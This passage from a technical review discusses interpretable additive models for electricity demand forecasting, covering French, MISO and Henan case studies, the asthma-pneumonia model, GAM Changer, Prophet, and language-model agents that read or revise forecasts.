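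Weather correction depends more than ordinary forecasting does on how the model splits demand between season and temperature. A model that attributes too much of the winter peak to the season will forecast a typical January well. But it will correct too little for a mild January, and the analyst will report savings that were due to the weather.

### Separating weather errors from model errors

A load model that runs on forecast temperatures inherits their errors. De Vilmarest and colleagues ran the same adaptive GAM on three weather forecasts, one from Météo-France and two from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The temperatures typically differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 °C. The table gives the RMSE for French demand 24 hours ahead, in megawatts:

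| Weather input | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Météo-France (Arpège) | 1,117 | 1,004 |
| ECMWF (HRES) | 1,112 | 1,000 |
| ECMWF (EPS) | 1,251 | 1,072 |
| Equal average of the three load forecasts | 1,097 | 957 |
| Average with weights chosen on 2021–2022 | 1,085 | 961 |

Moving from HRES to EPS raised the error in 2023 from 1,112 to 1,251 MW. If errors from the weather and from the load model are unrelated, their squares add up, so the change is equivalent to an extra error of about 570 MW. This is a large effect from the choice of weather provider alone, but the comparison doesn't measure the total effect of weather errors, because all three forecasts may miss the same cold front. Measuring the total requires another run with observed temperatures.

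Averaging the three load forecasts helped because their errors partly cancelled out. An equal average gave most of the gain, and more elaborate weights improved on it only slightly in 2023 and not at all in 2024. De Vilmarest and colleagues also found that Météo-France's forecasts were more reliable in hot weather and ECMWF's in cold weather.

A large error is also more likely when the three forecasts disagree. The team therefore added the spread between them to a second additive model, which also uses the weather, the calendar and the level of demand to predict how uncertain the forecast is. Even without the spread, averaging the forecasts and modelling the uncertainty cut the quantile loss, the uneven penalty used to fit quantile GAMs, by 18% at the lower end of the range (the 1% quantile) and by 11% at the upper end (the 99% quantile), compared with the adaptive GAM on Météo-France weather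 alone. Adding the spread raised these gains to 21% and 17%. The upper end matters most for reserves because it shows how high demand might go.

RTE also needs forecasts for the next few minutes and hours. For these, the team adds a share of the latest known forecast error to the next forecast. The share is large for the next few hours, when errors tend to persist, and gets smaller for forecasts further ahead.

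### Forecasts for a US grid operator

The most detailed case for giving components to operators comes from work with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the transmission grid for about 42 million people in 15 US states. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* describes how MISO's control-room staff watch a forecast for each utility's territory and adjust it when they think the model is missing something, sometimes under time pressure. They need to see what each input has contributed to adjust the forecast with confidence.

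The researchers, two of whom work for MISO, built an additive model with five components:

1. A trend made of straight pieces.
2. Daily, weekly and yearly seasons made of sine and cosine waves.
3. An autoregression, in which a neural network reads the past 15 days of demand after the model has removed the trend, seasons and holidays.
4. A temperature effect from a separate neural network, which uses temperature forecasts.
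5. Fixed amounts for US holidays.

Each utility has its own trend and seasons, but all share the two networks. The model also predicts a range for each hour. The team trained it on hourly demand in 37 utility territories from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on the first nine months of 2021. The team scored the forecasts made at 2 pm for the following day, as MISO does in its own evaluations.

| Model | RMSE (MW) | MAPE (%) | Mean absolute scaled error |
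|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour two days earlier | 251 | 9.46 | 1.00 |
| ARIMA | 206 | 7.35 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 157 | 5.76 | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 145 | 5.53 | 0.59 |
| Additive model | 105 | 4.21 | 0.58 |

The additive model's MAPE was 24% lower than XGBoost's, but its scaled error was almost the same. The scaled error divides each utility's error by that of the naive forecast in the first row, which adjusts for how hard the utility is to predict. Suppose the naive forecast has an error of 5% at a steady utility and 30% at a volatile one. If a new model raises the error at the steady utility from 3.0% to 3.4% and cuts it at the volatile one from 15.0% to 12.6%, the average MAPE falls from 9% to 8%, but the average scaled error stays at 0.55. Something similar probably happened here, since the additive model helped most at utilities with large errors.

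XGBoost had the same inputs as the additive model, which makes the comparison fairer than many. However, the team gave it settings equivalent to the additive model's and described no separate search for its best ones, and boosted trees usually improve a lot with tuning. The results support the claim that the additive model loses no accuracy at this level, but are weaker evidence that it is a quarter better.

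The components make some forecasts easy to follow. In one June week, temperatures at an anonymous utility reached 100 °F (38 °C), and the temperature component added a lot to the daytime forecast. It shrank when the weather cooled between Saturday and Sunday. Friday's demand had been lower than expected, so the autoregression lowered Saturday's forecast. An operator who knew that Friday's drop came from a one-day factory closure could have removed that reduction.

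### Tracing errors to single substations

The second half of the MISO study divides the forecast by place. One utility's territory contains more than 100 buses, which are points on the network, such as substations, where local demand is measured. The study compares two ways of forecasting their demand. The first forecasts demand for the whole utility and gives each bus its historical share. The second forecasts demand at every bus with one shared model and adds up the results.

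Forecasts based on historical shares were much less accurate than the direct forecasts, with an average error per bus of 7.79 MW against 0.38 MW. Their scaled error of 2.06 was about twice that of the naive forecast. For the utility's total demand, the sum of the bus forecasts was about as accurate as the single forecast, with errors of 12.75 and 13.09 MW. Dividing the buses into three groups with similar patterns and training a model for each group reduced the error to 11.92 MW.

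The bus forecasts let an operator see where an error comes from. In one summer week, two buses caused much of the large error on Thursday afternoon. Around noon on Friday, the errors at individual buses grew, but the utility's total error fell because one large bus began to have an error in the opposite direction, which offset the others. The team also ranked the buses by their contribution to the largest 10% of errors, so that operators and data scientists know which ones to examine first.

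The team proposes using the same bus forecasts to correct the utility's forecast after a hurricane. Suppose the utility's forecast is 1,000 MW and the storm has disconnected three buses with forecasts of 18, 9 and 5 MW. The operator subtracts 32 MW. If half the customers on a bus still have power, the operator subtracts only half of that bus's forecast. Without bus forecasts, the operator has to use historical shares, the method that had the large errors. The correction also works when the utility's forecast comes from a different system.

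An operator can trace errors and subtract the forecasts of disconnected buses because each bus is forecast separately, not because the model is additive. One XGBoost forecast per bus would let the operator do both.

The components matter more in the team's example of a pandemic lockdown. The effect of temperature should stay about the same, but the weekly pattern should change, in opposite directions at buses that serve homes and buses that serve offices. An operator could therefore adjust only the weekly component at each type of bus. But the autoregression uses recent demand, so it will soon start to lower the forecast for office districts by itself. Unless the operator then reduces the manual adjustment, the forecast will include the effect of the lockdown twice.

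The evidence that the components help operators is an argument based on static graphs. The study measured only the accuracy of the model's forecasts, so it did not test the abstract's claim that the system lets operators adjust forecasts with "unprecedented confidence and accuracy". No operator used the graphs, and nobody compared corrections made with and without them. The paper proposes an interactive display as future work.

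### France in the spring of 2020

A good additive forecaster can fail quickly, as happened during the first French lockdown. Obst and colleagues trained EDF-style GAMs on data from 2012 to August 2019. The MAPE was 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, but 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, because the model kept forecasting ordinary weekdays while offices, shops and factories were closed. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand because the errors were so large.

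Refitting the whole model was impractical, since it has hundreds of coefficients and there were only a few days of lockdown data. The team instead kept every component curve fixed and gave each one a weight that could change daily. For each half-hour of the day, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{\theta}_t^\top f_t$$

where $f_t$ is a list containing the number 1 and the day's contribution from each component, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The list $\hat{\theta}_t$ contains the baseline and the current weights, ten numbers in all.

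A Kalman filter updates the weights after each day's demand $y_t$ is known:

$$\hat{\theta}_{t+1} = \hat{\theta}_t + \frac{P_t f_t}{f_t^\top P_t f_t + \sigma^2}\,\bigl(y_t - \hat{\theta}_t^\top f_t\bigr)$$

$$P_{t+1} = P_t - \frac{P_t f_t f_t^\top P_t}{f_t^\top P_t f_t + \sigma^2} + Q_t$$

The bracket in the first equation is the forecast error. The fraction divides the error among the weights, and a weight changes more if its component was large that day or if the weight's estimate is uncertain. The matrix $P_t$ holds this uncertainty, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of ordinary random errors. The second equation lowers the uncertainty after each observation and then adds $Q_t$, which describes how far the weights may drift in a day.

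In an invented example, a model has only a baseline of 55 GW and a temperature weight of 3 GW. On a cold evening the rescaled temperature contribution is 1.5, so the forecast is 55 + 3 × 1.5 = 59.5 GW. Offices have just closed, and demand is only 56.5 GW. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and an uncertainty of 0.25 for each weight, the filter lowers the baseline to 54.6 GW and the temperature weight to 2.4 GW. The forecast for an equally cold evening is then 58.2 GW, which removes a little under half of the 3 GW error.

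The filter has also lowered the temperature weight, although closing offices may not have changed how people heat their homes. Because the evening was cold, the filter could not distinguish a smaller heating effect from a lower baseline. Data from later, milder evenings would help separate the two, so operators should wait until the weather has varied before treating the weights as an explanation.

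### Letting the weights jump

The main difficulty is choosing how fast the weights should move. If $Q_t$ is zero, the filter treats the weights as constant and gives equal importance to every day since 2012, so a week of lockdown hardly changes them. A large $Q_t$ makes the filter react quickly but lets random errors disturb the weights in normal times. Obst and colleagues chose a small $Q_t$ from past data and reset it to a large value once, at the start of the lockdown. In the invented example, this would raise each uncertainty from 0.25 to 1.25. After one evening's error, the next forecast would then fall to 57.1 GW, removing about 80% of the error instead of 45%.

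| Forecast (MAPE, %) | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with ARIMA correction of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Kalman weights, no drift | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman weights, with drift | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman weights, with drift and a jump | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| All coefficients fine-tuned | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
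| GAM with Italian changes only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Combined forecast | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Drift alone cut the first month's error to 3.66%, and the jump cut it to 2.73%. Someone had to give the filter the date of the break. This was easy for a lockdown, which the government announced, but would be harder for a gradual change in habits.

The team also repaired the model by fine-tuning it. They adjusted all the historical model's coefficients in small steps to fit the lockdown data, and stopped early to preserve what it had learned before. The result was almost as accurate as the other repair, with an error of 2.78%. Nearly all the change was in the lagged-load coefficients. Monday's fell and Saturday's rose because the usual differences between days had disappeared.

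### Borrowing from Italy and from Saturdays

Neither repair could help on the first day of lockdown, when there were no French lockdown data to learn from. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues fitted a similar GAM to Italian demand, fine-tuned it on the days since 28 February, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added the results to the French coefficients.

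On 16 and 17 March, the RMSE was 1,984 MW with the Italian changes, 2,674 MW with the Kalman filter and jump, and 3,005 MW with the ordinary GAM. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and by the second period the forecast with the Italian changes was much worse than the ordinary GAM's. Changes borrowed from another country are useful for the first days, but a forecaster has to replace them as local data come in.

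The combined forecast was a weighted average of 12 forecasts, with weights that depended on their recent errors. One of the 12 came from the ordinary GAM with every day coded as a Saturday. Its own error was 6.09% in the first month, but it forecast too low while most of the others forecast too high, so including it reduced the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, when the other models had adapted, including it raised the combined error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%. An analyst could average the component contributions with the same weights, although one of the 12, an ARIMA model, has no components.

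Because Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures, EDF's errors in real operation would have been larger than those in the table.

### The savings winter of 2022–23

The energy crisis was in some ways a harder test, because demand fell over several weeks and stayed low for months, with no single obvious date for the break. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for September 2022 to February 2023 and found that a fixed GAM trained on earlier years kept overestimating demand.

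| Forecaster | MAPE, all days (%) | MAPE, without holidays (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GAM with Kalman weights, no drift | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| GAM with Kalman weights, with drift | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GAM with Viking weights | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Online additive model | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The random forest did no better than the fixed GAM, so the problem was not specific to additive models. Letting the weights drift nearly halved the error. Viking is a version of the Kalman filter that also estimates how much drift to allow, so nobody has to supply the date of a break, but it was only slightly more accurate here.

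The online additive model, which the team developed, treats each weight as a smooth curve over time:

$$\hat{y}_t = h_0(t) + \sum_j \bigl(1 + h_j(t)\bigr)\, g_j(x_{j,t})$$

$g_j$ is the fixed curve for input $j$, and $h_j$ is its correction. If $h_j$ is −0.08 for temperature, the model shrinks every temperature contribution by 8%. A penalty keeps the corrections near zero unless recent data justify larger ones, so in stable periods the model returns to the original GAM. The team chose the strength of the penalty on data from the 2020 lockdown so that the model could adapt to another break.

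The software solves for all the corrections exactly with linear algebra. It can test about 9,200 versions of the model in under two minutes on one graphics processor, while Viking needed more than 45 minutes to test as many on ten ordinary processors. In a repeat of a 2021 contest on post-pandemic forecasting, the method had a mean absolute error of 9.9 GW, against 10.9 GW for the winning Viking entry.

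An operator could plot the corrections to see which components shrank during the crisis. But savings mostly in the cold months could appear as a smaller temperature effect, a lower seasonal peak or a lower baseline, and the forecast would be nearly the same in each case. Data on what people were doing would help to tell these explanations apart.

Doumèche and colleagues had tried this in 2023, using mobile phone data from Orange to build an index of how many people were at work. In a GAM, demand rose with the index, and the same curve covered ordinary days and holidays. Adding the index and other phone data cut the fixed GAM's error for the savings winter only from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the drifting version's from 1.9% to 1.7%. Updating the weights therefore reduced the error far more than adding the new inputs. But an operator can look up the index and question whether it explains a change in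 demand, while a drifting weight only shows that something has changed.

### Adaptive models since the crisis

Adapting the weights has still reduced errors in calmer years. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, trained models on 2018 to 2023 and forecast French demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. Adapting a fixed GAM's weights with a Kalman filter cut its MAPE from 2.16% to 1.85% and its RMSE from 1,504 MW to 1,280 MW. The filter skipped its update on holidays and on working days between two days off, because errors on those days don't indicate the level of demand on normal days.

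Two newer methods were more accurate than the adaptive GAM. TiDE, a neural network trained on the same data, had a MAPE of 1.72%, and the team's own model, SigAdapt, had a MAPE of 1.66%. The pretrained Chronos-2, which was not trained on French data, was the least accurate at 2.45%, with its largest errors on public holidays and during cold spells. All the models used observed temperatures.

SigAdapt is still a sum, but its parts are harder to interpret. It replaces hand-made inputs such as smoothed temperatures with signatures, which are standard numerical summaries of the path that temperature and demand followed over a recent window. The simplest summaries amount to a net change or an average, while more complex ones describe how the two series moved together. The model multiplies each summary by a coefficient, adds the results in groups, and uses a Kalman filter to adjust each group's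 weight. It does this for six windows, from 2 to 168 days long, and combines the six forecasts.

An operator can see that the third group added 800 MW to tomorrow's forecast, but the group mixes past temperatures with past demand and has no everyday name. The adaptive GAM's RMSE was about 10% higher than SigAdapt's, which is roughly how much accuracy an operator gives up to keep components called temperature, holiday and time of year. The gap may be smaller for a GAM with better inputs, because Drobac and colleagues compared SigAdapt with only one GAM formula.

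## How can an expert correct a component, and does the forecast improve?

A Kalman filter re-weights components only after errors have appeared. An operator who hears on Monday that a region's offices will close on Tuesday can correct the forecast before the error occurs, but has to decide whether to change the total or one of the components.

Suppose the weekday component adds 8 GW at 10:00 and 2 GW at 22:00, and the temperature component adds 3 GW at 10:00 and 6 GW at 22:00. The closures halve the weekday effect and change nothing else. The table compares four responses, with invented figures in GW and a plus sign where the forecast is too high:

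| Correction | Error at 10:00 | Error at 22:00 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.0 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| Cut the total by 2.5 at both hours | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Halve the weekday component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the temperature component by mistake | +2.5 | −2.0 | 2.25 |

No flat cut can bring the average error below 1.5 GW, because the closures remove four times as much demand in the morning as at night. Halving the weekday component removes the error. But an operator who corrects the wrong component does worse than with a flat cut. The forecast for 22:00 is then 2 GW too low, and on a grid a forecast that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high.

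If the closures have already begun, past errors can help identify the right component. An error of 4 GW at 10:00 could mean that the weekday effect has halved. It could also mean that the weekday effect is an eighth smaller and the temperature effect is zero (1 + 3 = 4). The second explanation would make the forecast 6.25 GW too high at 22:00, but the actual error was 1 GW, so the errors at these two hours are enough to reject it. If two components had the same shape over the day, errors from more hours would not help to tell them apart.

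### A term that made asthma look protective

The best-known correction of a single component comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As Caruana and colleagues recount, one model was made of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

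The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still chose logistic regression, because they could not tell which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

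Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to records of 14,199 patients from the project. It had the highest AUC of the five models they compared (0.858, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression), and asthma again appeared to lower the risk. This time the effect was one graph among 56, which an expert can set to zero or redraw so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs are centred, so removing one does not shift the average risk score. Two other graphs showed a suspiciously lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either effect.

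Removing the asthma term would probably make predictions slightly worse on the historical records, because the asthma patients in those records did survive more often. The records cannot show how these patients would have fared at home, so a test on past data cannot measure the benefit of the edit. Caruana (2022) argues in slides for a talk that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under present care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

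Some load components are also used for both forecasting and decisions. The estimated effect of French tariff days, for example, suits tomorrow's forecast but needs correcting before a planner uses it to decide whether to call an extra tariff day. Corrections are simpler to test in everyday forecasting, because once demand is known, forecasters can check whether the edit reduced the error.

### Redrawing a curve by hand

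Caruana and colleagues' suggestion originally required someone who could write code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, turned it into GAM Changer, a program that displays each curve in a web browser. The expert selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with the neighbouring part or delete its effect. The expert can also make it rise or fall steadily, and the software then finds the closest such curve to the old one, giving more weight to bins with more data.

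After each edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all the validation records, for the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. It also keeps a history of edits with the editor's comments, and the editor can undo any edit.

A team including two physicians used the program on the pneumonia model. The age curve dropped for patients over 100 to about the level of patients 30 years younger, probably because there were few such patients or because people who live that long are unusually robust. The team levelled the curve there. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, which is two patients in the sample of 5,000. The edit affected 28 patients, and the two new errors were survivors whom the model now classed as likely to die. The program's comparison of the 28 with the rest of the data showed that they were disproportionately women.

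An edit that affects so few records barely changes overall accuracy, just as a few badly forecast holidays barely change it in a load model. A load forecaster who redraws the temperature curve above 38 °C should therefore check the errors on the hottest days separately.

The team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104 °F (about 39.5 °C), perhaps because doctors delayed treatment while they waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, preferring false alarms to missed cases. For breathing rate, the physician wanted the predicted risk never to fall as the rate rose, but rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom have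 sepsis.

Seven data scientists who already used GAMs then tried the program on a model of loan repayment. They rated its ease of use at 6.1 out of 7 on average, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. But they disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since these applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the low scores anyway, one because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another would not edit the curve without asking a finance expert, and one kept the pattern but smoothed its bumps.

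Wang and colleagues did not test whether the participants' edits improved predictions. The nearest thing to evidence is one participant's report that removing small bumps and making curves monotone had improved his own models after deployment. Another participant worried that people could add any relationship they liked, and Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful edits.

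### Editing one curve or refitting them all

GAM Changer changes only the selected curve, so a correct edit can make the forecast worse in a load model with overlapping inputs.

Take the earlier example in which temperature and season could both explain the winter swing in demand. The model gives half of the swing to each, so temperature adds 0.625 GW per degree below 12 °C and the season curve adds 5 GW in early January. Suppose heating records show that the true figure is 1.25 GW per degree, with no separate seasonal effect, and an expert redraws only the temperature curve:

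| Model | Typical January evening, 4 °C (GW) | Cold snap, −2 °C (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 60 | 67.5 |
| Before the edit | 60 | 63.75 |
| Temperature curve redrawn, season unchanged | 65 | 72.5 |
| Temperature curve redrawn, season refitted | 60 | 67.5 |

The expert was right about heating, but the edit made the forecast for every ordinary January evening 5 GW too high because the season curve still contained half of the heating demand. Refitting the season curve around the new temperature curve removes the double counting and also corrects the cold-snap forecast.

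Refitting the pneumonia model after deleting its asthma input would be a mistake. The model also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the curves for these inputs could take over part of asthma's apparent protective effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves change when an analyst adds or removes inputs and retrains. A hospital that wants to remove an effect should therefore leave the other curves alone, while a load forecaster who wants accurate totals should normally refit.

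### Prophet's settings and warnings

Prophet refits the whole model after every change. Its users do not draw curves but change the assumptions behind them. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe the settings they gave to analysts at Facebook who knew their products well but had little training in statistics:

- the size of the market, at which growth should level off
- dates when the trend may have changed, such as a product launch
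- a list of holidays and other events
- how flexible the trend should be, and how strongly past seasons should carry over into the future

An analyst with hundreds of forecasts cannot inspect them all, so the software flags the ones to check. It fits the model to the data available at several past dates and compares each forecast with what happened. For a 180-day forecast, these dates would be about 90 days apart. The type of error suggests the remedy. If Prophet is much worse than a simple baseline, the analyst should check its trend or seasonal components. If every method has a large error on the same date, that date is probably an outlier. If the error jumps from one past date to the next, the series may have changed, and the analyst can add a changepoint.

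Adding a changepoint by hand can make the forecast worse. In the earlier shop example, sales jumped a month ago from 1,000 to 1,200 units a day. Prophet's trend is a continuous line, so a changepoint on that date lets the slope change but not the level. If the smoothing is weak, the best fit climbs from about 1,000 to 1,300 over the month and then keeps rising by about 10 units a day. The forecast without the changepoint was 1,077, which was too low, but the new one would soon be far too high, even though the analyst had identified the correct date. Two changepoints a day apart would allow a step, as would a yes-or-no input that starts on the day of the jump.

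Taylor and Letham compared Prophet's default settings with other automatic methods, so their comparison does not measure what analysts add. They wrote that they had "only anecdotal empirical evidence" that analysts improve accuracy.

### Shape constraints and a heat wave in Henan

The most direct test on electricity demand is *Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023), from Alibaba. It starts from the observation that power-industry experts know the shape of a curve better than its values. In a hot summer, an expert expects demand to rise with temperature, and to rise faster at 36 °C than at 34 °C. Above about 41 °C the rise should slow, because nearly all the air conditioners are already running. But the expert usually cannot say how many megawatts each degree adds.

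The tool by Yang and colleagues lets an expert constrain any part of a curve to be rising, falling, convex (each step up is at least as large as the one before) or concave (each step is at most as large as the one before). The data still determine the sizes of the steps. Yang and colleagues criticise GAM Changer for leaving the other curves unchanged, which can increase the error. Their tool refits every curve after each edit.

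The model learns by boosting, one input at a time, like an EBM. But each small addition is made of connected straight lines instead of steps, so the curves have slopes. At the end of the data a curve continues at its last slope, while an EBM's stays flat. When an expert has set a constraint, the update for a curve $f$ is

$$f^{\text{new}} = \alpha f^{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,P\bigl(f^{\text{old}} + \mu g\bigr)$$

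Here $g$ is the piecewise linear fit to the current errors, $\mu$ is a small step size and $P$ replaces the curve with a nearby one that satisfies the constraint. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the old curve is kept.

To make a curve rise, $P$ averages two rising curves that enclose the original. Suppose the values at 30, 32, 34 and 36 °C are 1.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 3.0 GW. One curve takes the highest value up to each temperature (1.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0), and the other takes the lowest value from that temperature onwards (1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 3.0). Their average is 1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 3.0, which no longer falls between 32 and 34 °C. For a convex curve, the software applies the same operation to the steps between neighbouring values. The average of two rising curves also rises, and averaging preserves the other three constraints too, so blending in the old curve cannot break a constraint that the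 old curve already satisfies.

The tool's other control changes how much past days count. An expert selects a period on a graph of past load, and each click on a button doubles the weight of those records in the next fit. A second button reduces the weight of outliers.

Yang and colleagues tested both controls on load in Henan, a province in central China. The data had a record every 15 minutes from May to October, with 18 inputs covering weather, calendar and past load. They trained on data up to the end of June 2022 and tested on 1 to 25 July. On 14 July the province's average skin temperature (the temperature of the ground surface) passed 40 °C. The table gives the square root of the average squared percentage error, so 0.07 means a typical error of about 7%:

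| Model | 1–25 July | 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.0878 | 0.0736 |
| Spline GAM (pyGAM) | 0.0893 | 0.0807 |
| GAM with stepped curves (FLAM) | 0.0860 | 0.0937 |
| Alibaba's GAM, unedited | 0.0859 | 0.0723 |
| After re-weighting hot days | – | 0.0520 |
| After re-weighting and a constraint | – | 0.0475 |

Before the edit, Alibaba's model was only 2% better than the EBM on the hot day. The team then increased the weight of past days with similar weather by clicking the button 16 times, and the error fell by 28%. Most of the visible improvement came before 3:00 and after 20:00, not during the afternoon heat.

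If all 16 clicks applied to the same records, each of those records counted as 65,536 ordinary ones, more than the 43,488 in the whole data set. The refitted model was then close to a model of hot days alone, and its temperature curve went wrong at low temperatures. The team required the curve to rise between 0 and 25 °C, which reduced the error from 0.0520 to 0.0475. This constraint suits a data set without winter months, but in a full-year model it would contradict heating demand. The error was measured on a day when most temperatures were probably above 25 °C, so much of the improvement must have come from changes in the other curves during the refit.

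The paper puts the final error at about 54% of the EBM's, but this compares the edited model's error on 14 July (0.0475) with the EBM's error over the whole test period (0.0878). The EBM's error on 14 July was 0.0736, so the correct ratio for that day is 65%.

The error fell by a third, which is a large reduction, but the evidence that editing helps is weak because the test covers a single day. Yang and colleagues also made the edits themselves, apparently after seeing how the unedited model had performed on that day. They give no error for the edited model on the other July days, when such heavy weights could easily have made the forecasts worse. Nor did they re-weight the EBM, although re-weighting works with almost any model. A better test would have fixed the edits at the end of June and scored the edited model on every hot day that followed.

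Alibaba has built the tool into eForecaster, its electricity forecasting product, which several Chinese provinces use. The paper reports no accuracy figures for edits by staff there.

### Language models as readers of curves

An expert may not have time to inspect 56 graphs, let alone the 288 in the French load formula. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave the task to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They wrote out each curve as a list of input ranges and values, and asked about one curve at a time. This works because an additive model can be split into separate curves, each with a short description. The whole pneumonia model was too long for the version of GPT-4 they used, but its longest curve took up only about 7% of the input limit.

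They tested basic reading skills on 31 curves from several data sets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the value of a curve at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also described 9 of 50 other curves as steadily rising or falling when they were not, though most of the 9 nearly were. The tests used models from June 2023, so current models should do considerably better.

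When asked to find something surprising in the pneumonia model, GPT-4 pointed out that the predicted risk of death fell at very high levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It suggested that the data there might be sparse, or that such patients might receive more aggressive care, which also explains the asthma effect. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful.

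A language model might, however, answer from its training data instead of the curve. To test this, Bordt and colleagues reversed the effect of sex in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and remarked that this was counterintuitive. It also described the curves correctly when the team inverted them in a model of iris flowers. These are only two examples, and the team recommends treating the answers as suggestions for a person to check.

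An expert who reads one curve at a time can also miss a fault. In the winter example, each curve looks reasonable by itself, and the expert can tell only from the errors during cold snaps that the season curve contains half of the heating.

### Language models that revise the forecast

More recent systems let a language model change the numbers. *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025) divides the stages of building a load forecast among several language-model agents that a user can talk to, and reports better accuracy on two data sets when the user gave informed guidance.

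*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built by a team at the travel company Trip.com, that revises a finished forecast. The agent cannot alter past data or the original forecast. It can multiply, raise or limit the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days, and it must record its evidence and confidence for each change. All of these edits apply to the total, so the agent can multiply three days by 0.6 without identifying which component was wrong.

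The team tested it on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route, starting from a forecast by TimesFM, a pretrained time-series model. For the Spring Festival of 2026, the agent looked up sales on the matching days of the previous year's festival and used them as the new forecast. The mean absolute percentage error over the nine holiday days fell from 263% to 33%. Prophet's error was 156%.

A longer test covered 126 days with four holidays. Liao and colleagues report the mean absolute error for the whole period and for each holiday, from which the error on ordinary days follows. Sales are in arbitrary units:

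| Method | All 126 days | 20 holiday days | Other 106 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 260 | 558 | 204 |
| Prophet | 183 | 342 | 153 |
| TimesFM revised by the agent | 186 | 85 | 205 |

The agent cut the holiday error by 85% and left the forecasts for ordinary days unchanged. Prophet was more accurate on ordinary days, by enough to match the agent overall, so the agent would probably have done best starting from Prophet's forecast. The holiday gain is also weak evidence about language models in particular, because a holiday curve in a good additive forecaster copies the shape of last year's holiday too. Prophet did badly on the holiday partly because its holiday effect was nearly uniform across the festival.

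The agent can also store lessons from its errors. In a three-week trial, the stored lessons made the second week's forecast slightly worse (a MAPE of 13.2% instead of 12.4%) and the third week's better (5.2% instead of 8.0%). Two weeks are too few to tell whether storing lessons helps.

### Judging each input before changing the total

When several inputs act at once, a forecast error does not show which effect was wrong. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells more than forecast during a promotion on a rainy day. The promotion may have worked better than expected, the rain may have kept fewer people away, or rain may change how customers respond to promotions.

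Their system starts from a Chronos-2 forecast based on past values alone. A language model then labels each input's expected effect on each step of the forecast, using five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only then chooses the size of the adjustment. Once the actual values arrive, the language model proposes four alternative sets of labels that could explain the error. The system computes the adjustment each set would have produced and stores the best one if it would have improved on the original forecast.

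The adjustments lowered Chronos-2's mean absolute error by 10% on week-ahead forecasts of hourly European electricity load, and by 9% on daily sales at the German drugstore chain Rossmann. The starting forecast had no access to weather or promotions, although Chronos-2 can use such inputs. Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra information, and judging the inputs separately accounts for at most part of it.

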